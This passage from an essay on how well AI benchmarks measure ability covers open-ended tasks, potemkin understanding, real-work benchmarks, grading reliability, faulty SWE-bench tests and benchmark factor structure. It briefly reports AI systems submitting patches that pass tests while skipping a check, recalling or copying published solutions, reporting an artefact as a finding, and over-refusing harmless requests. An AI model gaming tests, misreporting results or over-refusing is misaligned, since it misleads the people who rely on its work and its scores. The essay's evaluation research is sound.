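A good plan would draw lots among the 600 applicants, as the council did with the garden-centre memberships. The solver also has to decide how many places to offer. With two groups of equal size, each tutored pupil and the matching untutored one cost £320 together, so the money covers 187 pupils in each group. But untutored pupils cost only £10 each, so it is better to offer slightly fewer places and test everyone:

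180 × £300 + 600 × £10 = £60,000

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a measure of how far pupils typically are from the average. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then

1.96 × 15 × √(1/180 + 1/420) ≈ 2.6 points

With 187 pupils in each group, it would be 3.0 points. The unequal plan gives a more precise answer for the same money, though a council that wanted to tutor as many children as possible could reasonably choose the other one. Under a third plan, the council might spend some of the money on a test at the start, since earlier scores help to explain later ones. The task doesn't mention the standard deviation, so the solver has to notice that it's needed, then ask for it or state an assumption.

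Halfway through the year, the tester adds a complication:

> Of the 180 pupils with places, 45 have stopped attending. Most of them were weak at maths to begin with. The tutors will refund £100 for each of them. What should change?

The 45 pupils who left should be counted even though they didn't get the full tutoring, because leaving them out can bias the result. Suppose the tutoring has no effect, and those who left average 40 points in the summer test while the 135 who stayed average 60. The whole group of 180 then averages 55, and so do the pupils who lost the draw. Comparing only the pupils who stayed with those who lost the draw would show a false benefit of five points, well outside the margin of error.

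A better revision would keep everyone in their original group and spend the £4,500 refund on making sure that the 45 take the summer test, at home if necessary. Giving the empty places to pupils who lost the draw would be kind, but it would be another mistake because it would put tutored pupils in the untutored group.

The study then measures the effect of offering a place. If tutoring adds four points for pupils who stay and nothing for those who leave, the offer adds 4 × 135/180 = 3 points on average. The council needs the three-point figure to decide whether to pay for more places, while a parent whose child would attend every week would want the four-point figure.

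The table compares what a marker could see in a good response with what a solver might do if it knew only the stock reply.

| Part of the work | Evidence of skill | What the stock reply leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Separates the effect of offering tutoring from the effect of attending | An explanation of why last year's figures prove nothing |
| Making a fair comparison | Draws lots among the applicants | Advice to "control for other factors" |
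| Working within the budget | Compares what different group sizes would cost and how precise they would be | A request for a large sample |
| Noticing a problem | Sees that the pupils who left were weaker | A comparison without the missing pupils |
| Revising the plan | Keeps the original groups and pays to test those who left | The first plan again, with a warning about missing data |

The garden-centre item showed almost none of this, because its writer had already framed the question and nothing went wrong afterwards. But a solver may have learned in a statistics course to draw lots and keep the original groups, and over 400 versions of the tutoring task, that advice would soon become another argument template. The tester would have to vary the complication as well as the programme. Pupils who lost the draw might hire private tutors in one version, and head teachers might refuse to let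 a lottery decide who gets help in another.

### Explaining an idea and using it

An exam could test the same knowledge much more easily by asking what it means for a third factor to explain a correlation. A person who answers well can usually recognise an example, so teachers accept the explanation as evidence of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference may fail for language models.

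They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every text that fits the concept and 0 to every text that doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. The interpretations that people might hold form a set *F*_h, and those that language models might hold form a set *F*_l. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* with this property:

if *f* is in *F*_h and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

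Nobody with a human misconception could get every question in *S* right. Someone who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing them, so a few questions are enough to expose the misconception. A model's misconceptions might be less consistent, so that it defines haiku correctly and then misjudges the poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

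The paper concludes that a keystone for people is a valid test for models if *F*_l = *F*_h. Elsewhere it makes the stronger claim that tests designed for people are valid for models *only* if models and people misunderstand in the same ways. The mathematics doesn't support the "only", because an exam would still work on models with quite different misconceptions if its questions exposed those too. The argument does show that a model's success in a human exam can't by itself establish that the questions would expose its misconceptions, so someone has to check.

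Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, mostly from 2024, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model defined a concept and then had to use it in three ways. For the third-factor problem, the equivalent tasks would be to say which of several studies have it, invent a study that has it, and change the garden-centre study to remove it, perhaps by drawing lots.

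The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. These are their error rates on the other tasks when the definition was right:

| Task | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

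The paper gives the first average as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore got just over a quarter of those questions wrong, rather than most of them.

One possible objection is that people who can define a concept also make mistakes when they use it. The psychology questions used 40 posts, labelled by behavioural scientists, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with the experts about some of those posts. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then agrees that it doesn't rhyme. But a few examples can't show how much of the 27.5% consists of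 such strange errors. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would be a better test.

Another objection is that a single definition is too little to count as a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the pupil understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications, and found that this helped only modestly. But their criterion for understanding was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions. If it had to get all ten right, a solver with 90% accuracy and random errors would pass only 35% of the time.

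Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. They see such contradictions as a sign that models hold conflicting versions of the same idea. That could explain GPT-4o's errors, but not many of DeepSeek-R1's, since it rarely contradicted itself and still got about half of the editing tasks wrong.

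In a last experiment, each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. Some answers were deliberately wrong, to detect models that mark everything correct. The grades were inconsistent with the answers 31% of the time. In the paper's example, a model correctly identifies people who share great-grandparents as second cousins. It then correctly answers that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but marks that answer wrong when grading. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a failure to understand the concept, but this one could just as easily be a mistake in counting generations.

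The models in the study are old, so its error rates don't show how often models err in late 2026. Its practical lesson for test makers still applies, which is that a test of whether a solver can use an idea should include tasks that require using it.

### Freelance projects and office work

Some newer benchmarks test models on work that professionals have already been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, computer-aided design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable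 5. Some of the increase may have come from the newer models' better supporting software.

A project counts only if a client would accept it, so a building plan with one serious mistake scores the same as an empty file. The score is therefore a good measure of how much freelance work an agent can take over, but it shows little about which part of the work went wrong.

The client has also done some of the thinking. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks and found the tasks well-defined and fairly self-contained. In a real job, someone has to find out what the client wants, and the brief may change halfway through, as it does in the tutoring task. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean AI could do a whole job.

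Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to test models on something closer to a whole job by using tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, a rubric listed what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

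The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually made them correctly the first time and staff had begun using it for that, so the average leaves out some of the work that models do best.

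In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a main finding about what the models could do. This closely resembles the tutoring study, because the missing answers, like the pupils who stopped attending, needed an explanation before anyone could draw a conclusion from the rest. Human researchers run into the same problem, as with the output limit in *CombEval*.

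A short-answer test would probably have missed this. A capable model would very likely say yes if asked whether a low output limit could distort an experiment. In the pilot, the model had to suspect its own set-up without being asked, while it was looking at an interesting result.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor would.

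On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Some of these weaknesses may have a common cause, since a model that overrates its first draft is less likely to revise it. If so, the gap between 82% and the employee standard could depend less on a model's knowledge than on whether it reviews its work. Epoch could test this by having a person point out a draft's flaws, without saying how to fix them, and then grading the revision.

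### Choosing between research proposals

A researcher also has to decide which plan is worth carrying out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have prompted each of 93 proposals written by people, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals in response to these questions.

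Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Some of the early disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

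An experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The evidence that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat guessing, and the scores are too imprecise to rank the models.

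Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the model may have been following a poor rule. Baig and colleagues have some evidence of what the rule was. On such pairs, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. A proposal can answer its question neatly and still be weak research.

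A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before choosing and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both scores, or change which proposals the researchers preferred. Another limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts, and a proposal they prefer can still fail when someone carries it out.

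### Research mathematics

Open tasks can also reveal abilities that a short test would miss. First Proof is a set of research problems chosen by mathematicians who wanted to know whether AI could help with questions they care about. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes its second round, held in June 2026 with ten problems from many areas of mathematics. The organisers insisted on testing publicly available models. OpenAI entered ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, and three academic groups entered their own systems.

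Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were small and easy to fix, the standard journals use to accept a paper with minor revisions. The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on whether one borderline answer counts. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the best system around the same ChatGPT model. When that model got stuck, it could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, so the score is for the whole system. The central model was the same, so the difference of about two problems must come from the extra help or from luck, which matters a lot with only ten problems.

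The solutions also show that the systems were good at finding obscure results in the literature and persistently trying well-known techniques on new problems. In one case, the problem's authors had thought of the successful strategy but considered it too tedious to pursue. The systems had to find out which techniques applied, and no item writer had arranged for one to fit. A set of 400 correlation items doesn't test this choice of pattern. A strict critic might still call this the use of templates, since the techniques were familiar. The systems also produced a great deal of worthless text, and experts had to work hard to separate the good proofs from the bad.

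## Where design and performance tasks mismeasure

First Proof's second round had ten problems, and Epoch's October study had 11 tasks. Using a few long tasks gives a tester depth but less breadth, which Messick sees as a trade-off between describing how someone handled one complex task and drawing conclusions about the wider ability. A solver that does badly on the tutoring study may be poor at planning research, or only poor at handling pupils who drop out. A handful of realistic tasks can therefore leave out as much of the construct as 400 items from one template.

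Construct-irrelevant variance also affects open tasks. Messick points out that realistic tasks come with contextual clues, which may have nothing to do with the ability being measured. A solver's score can also depend on the software it uses, the time it gets and the quality of the tests used to grade its work.

### Differences between tasks and between raters

Around 1990, American schools began trying experiments, essays and open-ended problems as alternatives to multiple-choice tests. People worried early on that markers would disagree. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) examined data from three school studies and two military ones. In one of the school studies, pupils found out which of three paper towels held the most water, used wires and bulbs to work out what was inside sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs preferred light or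 dark.

Differences between raters accounted for almost none of the variation in scores, so one well-trained rater was probably enough. The largest part of the variation came from an interaction between pupils and tasks, meaning that a pupil who did better than others on the paper towel task might do worse than them on the bug task.

| Assessment | Variation from the person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
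|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 82% | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| California's science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

A reliability of 1 would mean that the choice of tasks did not affect how people ranked. Linn, Baker and Dunbar had already noted the same pattern in writing tests in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (1991), where scores tended to vary more with the task than with the marker.

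Making the tasks more alike would not easily fix this. Pupils' relative results differed considerably even among the sealed boxes, which all posed the same kind of problem, and a more uniform set of tasks might represent the subject less well. Results also depended on the format. Pupils did two of the science tasks in four ways: with an observer watching, with a notebook, on a computer and as short written questions. The correlation between scores in any two formats averaged only 0.42.

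A 1999 follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, examines an objection to the original interpretation. Pupils usually did each task only once, so a poor result with the bugs could mean a weakness in that kind of experiment or just a bad day. Already in the 1993 data, among 26 pupils who did two tasks in both May and October, 59% of the variation came from pupils doing relatively well at one task in one month and at the other task in the other month. The sample was small, but the result suggests that repeating a task can matter as much as adding new ones.

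### How many tasks are enough?

The same method works when the test takers are language models. The generalizability coefficient estimates how well differences between models would hold up if the tester had chosen other tasks:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model by task) / *n*)

V(model) is the variance, or spread, of the models' averages over all the tasks the tester might have used. V(model by task) is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks, and *n* is the number of tasks. Suppose that the first variance is 1 and the second is 4:

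5 tasks: 1 / (1 + 4/5) ≈ 0.56

40 tasks: 1 / (1 + 4/40) ≈ 0.91

With five tasks, 44% of the variance in the models' average scores comes from the choice of tasks. It would take 16 tasks to reduce that share to 20%, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80.

Testers of models have one advantage over schools, because a model can do a task again without remembering its first attempt. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of model-by-task variance are luck that changes from run to run. Running each of the five tasks ten times would then raise G to

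1 / (1 + 1/5 + 3/50) ≈ 0.79

If only 1 unit is luck, the same fifty runs give a G of 0.62, and the tester would do better to write more tasks. A tester who runs each task once can't tell which situation applies.

Real benchmarks can need many more than 16 tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Differences in task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in results, and differences between the models explained 2.7%. The remaining 65% or so included luck and each model's particular strengths. If we use this remainder as V(model by task), G is 0.96 for all 642 tasks but only 0.29 for ten, and reaching 0.80 would take about a hundred. The three models were fairly close in ability, and a tester would need fewer tasks to separate a strong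 model from a weak one.

### When the rater is a model

The finding that scores depend little on who gives them was based on trained people who followed fixed scoring guides. It may not hold for language models that act as judges, or for research proposals, on which even experienced researchers often disagreed in *TASTE*.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine AI judges gave to answers from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt set-up. The judges differed in which systems they favoured. If a tester uses only one judge, adding questions makes the effect of the choice of questions disappear, but the judge's own preferences remain. However many questions there are, G can't rise above

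V(model) / (V(model) + V(model by judge))

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, raised it to 0.99. But this introduced another bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can offset that by showing each pair in both orders.

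### Faulty tests for programs

Programming benchmarks don't need a judge because they run the solver's work. SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from a real open-source Python project and the project's code. The model writes a patch, which is a change to the code, that must pass hidden tests the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. This set, called SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well models program.

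Later audits found that its tests accepted some wrong patches. In one task, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when the user had turned automatic evaluation off. The developers corrected the check. An AI system's patch skipped the check in that mode, so the library would accept coordinates that really were imaginary, but the patch still passed the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches from three systems. When they ran all the developers' tests, not just the test files changed with the original fix, 7.8% of those patches failed. After inspecting others by hand, they estimated that wrong patches had raised the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

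*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed all the existing ones, and 26.8% of the patches failed. But a patch failed if it behaved differently from the developers' patch on any new test, and a different solution isn't always wrong. When Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' versions, they judged only 28.6% certainly incorrect.

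Some tasks also revealed the solution or described the wrong problem. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an audit of 251 patches for the original SWE-bench, which found that about a third of the problem reports contained the complete solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that the problem report did not match the developers' change in 13.6% of tasks.

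Other faults made correct patches fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. One hidden test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Another checked the fixes for three separate bugs, although the description covered only one.

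That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a solver without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could recall details of some tasks or their original fixes. Memory helps most on these faulty tasks because it can supply what the description leaves out. A lead of a few points near the top could therefore have come from better recall.

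OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. The best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had overly lenient tests, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

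Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, chose to repair it. Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They rewrote unclear instructions but didn't change the hidden tests to match them. A second engineer then had to solve each revised task from its text alone. The team looked closely at 27 of the repaired instructions. Before the repair, every system they tried had failed 18 of these tasks. All the leading systems now solve 15, so flaws in the test had caused failures that looked like limits of the models.

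Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The original fixes are public and older than the models, so some of that success may still come from memory.

### Learning from stronger models

A benchmark can mark work correctly and still reward something other than the ability people think it measures. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can automate part of AI research. An agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The target is one of seven benchmarks, such as competition mathematics or function calling (writing correct requests to other programs). The agent chooses its own data and training method, and its score is the trained model's result on the target.

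The best agent averaged 23.2% across four base models, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own trained versions of those models. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, but they often failed because they gave answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they scored 18.1%. Much of the agents' apparent progress could therefore come from teaching a model how to present its answers, which Rank and colleagues expect to take agents to about 30% fairly easily.

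Goel (2026) argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that success on *PostTrainBench* depends heavily on distillation, which means training the small model on reasoning written by a stronger one. Ten hours on one processor is too little for most other methods, and reasoning written by strong models is often available online. According to Goel, the two best agents in June 2026, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, relied on distillation in most of their runs. Whether an agent found the most recent strong model to learn from was therefore a big factor in its score.

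The rules allow distillation, and Rank and colleagues mention it as a likely way to reach higher scores. Distillation is a relevant skill if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to train a small model with whatever is available. But people also treat the benchmark as a sign of whether AI could improve itself, and a company that already has the strongest model has no stronger model to distill from. Under that interpretation, access to better models' reasoning makes the task easier in a way that is irrelevant to self-improvement. Goel doesn't measure how much distillation adds to the scores. Repeating the runs without data written by stronger models would show how much it adds.

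The average score also hides differences in what the agents achieved. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the base models, with agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaging 30.8% and 30.3%. On function calling, however, the Claude agent scored 47% and the Kimi agent scored zero.

### Tools, time and settings

In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source one. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that the model could barely improve on the untrained baseline of 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with both scaffolds. Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode versions only once, but the 12-point gap is large compared with the differences they saw between repeated runs.

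The time limit also affects comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for all ten, so a shorter test would have favoured Claude. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high improved GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8%, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored slightly lower on high despite using about twice as many tokens.

Scaffolds mattered less in the study of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Changing the scaffold moved the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than two points, though it moved the score of Inkling, a weaker model, by 7.5. Thirteen runs still failed because the scaffold and the grader used different versions of a program. In the main test, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. Most passed anyway, but 13 failed, which was more than a third of the model's failures. Some of those 13 might have passed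 with more time.

Internet access can make a task too easy because the original fixes are public. Before Dan and colleagues cut off access, one leading model had submitted published solutions to 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access, it solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

Whether these influences are irrelevant depends on what the score is meant to show. A company that buys a programming assistant gets the scaffold along with the model, so it should want a score for both together. A researcher comparing how well two models reason should give them the same tools or try each with several. Adding tasks won't remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method, so testers have to vary that choice to see how much it matters, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains.

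### When a short test is better

Such checks are expensive. One full round of *PostTrainBench* with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 in computing, which is why Rank and colleagues ran many of the other agents only once. Expert labour adds to the cost even when a program does the marking. Reviewing the doubtful tasks in SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks and trained human graders, an approach it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

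Open tasks don't necessarily require solvers to reason. Linn and colleagues recall a geometry teacher in New York who won recognition because pupils did well in the state exam. The pupils had memorised the 12 proofs that might come up. Writing a proof is a performance task, but here it measured memory. Short problems with unfamiliar diagrams would have shown more about whether the pupils could do geometry.

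A rough calculation shows when a templated test can beat a set of design tasks. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and the ability of interest is

√G × *r*

where *r* is the correlation between that ability and whatever the test would measure if it had no random error. Suppose a tester can afford either five design tasks or 40 short items, each from a different template, and that the earlier variances of 1 and 4 apply to both. If the design tasks measure exactly the right ability, their *r* is 1 and the correlation is √0.56, or about 0.75. For the short items it is √0.91 × *r*, or about 0.95*r*. The short test is therefore the better measure if its *r* is above 0.78.

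The comparison makes the design tasks look better than they would in practice, because faulty tests and unsuitable tools would also lower their *r*. It does the same for the short test, because many real benchmarks draw their items from few templates, and related items add little information. With 40 good templates, a tester could reasonably prefer the short test for ranking models. But writing more templates would raise only G. If none of the items requires the solver to frame a problem or revise a plan, adding more won't change *r*.

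## Whether templated scores predict open-ended performance

The comparison between 40 short items and five design tasks depended on *r*, the correlation between the ability of interest and what a test would measure without random error. Testers can't observe the ability directly, so they can only infer *r* from how scores on different tests correlate.

### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

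Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other abilities. If a reasoning test ranked models in the same order as a geography quiz, its agreement with other reasoning tests wouldn't be evidence that it measured reasoning. Predictive evidence is a correlation with an outcome outside the test, usually a later one. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an employer who doesn't care how well workers handle blocks but uses a block test because it predicts something useful.

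In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking the first two kinds of evidence together by measuring several abilities with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a tester gives many models a templated test and an open one for each of two abilities. For causal reasoning, the tests are the 400 correlation items and the tutoring study. For arithmetic, they are numerical variants of Janet's egg problem and preparing a school's budget from a folder of receipts. The table shows three invented sets of results.

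| Pair of tests | What they share | Ability matters most | Format matters most | One general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation items and tutoring study | Ability | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Egg problems and school budget | Ability | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Correlation items and egg problems | Format | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Tutoring study and school budget | Format | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Correlation items and school budget | Neither | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
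| Tutoring study and egg problems | Neither | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

In the first set of results, tests of the same ability correlate most strongly, even though their formats differ. Pairs of tests that share neither an ability nor a format correlate at 0.30 on average. Sharing an ability adds 0.40 to that correlation, while sharing a format adds only 0.10.

The second set reverses those two figures. A model that does well on the correlation items will probably do well on the egg problems too, but its score poorly predicts how it would plan a study. This pattern is expected if the templated tests mostly measure skill with templated tests.

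In the third set, all the scores correlate with one another. The correlation items predict performance on the tutoring study at 0.81, but they predict performance on the school budget almost as well. A tester could use these items to forecast open-ended performance without evidence that they measure causal reasoning in particular.

### Reasoning tests and knowledge tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this kind of comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety. The benchmarks weren't designed to cover every ability in every format, so the researchers grouped them by what their makers set out to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

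Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. To check this on individual questions, Desai and colleagues fitted the Rasch formula twice to each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then measured how much better the second version predicted answers they had held back.

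| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One of each | 0.011 |
| One for refusing harmful requests, one for not refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The mixed pairs gained less than pairs of reasoning benchmarks did, though they should have gained the most if reasoning and knowledge were clearly separate. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do poorly on the other.

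The same approach can show that a benchmark measures something other than what its label suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. When BBQ was scored by accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias tests.

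Desai and colleagues also found signs of the invented table's second pattern. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The benchmarks that used a language model as judge were the most distinct, while multiple-choice tests and short answers marked by exact matching overlapped. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format on reasoning scores because it included refusal, which is hardly the same kind of ability. The study also left out tasks that need human markers or several rounds of interaction, so it included nothing like the tutoring study.

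### One factor behind most scores

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In language models, one such factor usually explains most of the variation in scores. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, compared with 40% to 60% for general intelligence in people, but the 90% figure comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

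Researchers disagree about how many factors explain the differences in models' scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that an earlier study of 29 models found three factors, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight among 60 models. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep, so finding a separate reasoning factor in one study is modest evidence that models have a separate reasoning ability.

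The general factor isn't necessarily an ability either. Larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can be closely correlated even if the skills they test have little to do with each other. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend lowered the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. The date trend also partly reflects real gains in capability.

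Cronbach and Meehl show how a correlation can limit how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait it is meant to measure. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If reasoning is likewise defined as independent of knowledge, and a reasoning test correlated 0.79 with a knowledge test, at least 62% of the reasoning test's reliable variation would come from something other than reasoning.

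Unless reasoning is defined as independent of knowledge, which few people would do, the correlation doesn't show how much of the score is reasoning. The general factor could contain most of a model's reasoning ability, in which case removing it would remove what the tester wanted to measure. But leaving it in makes almost any two benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

### Separating size from ability

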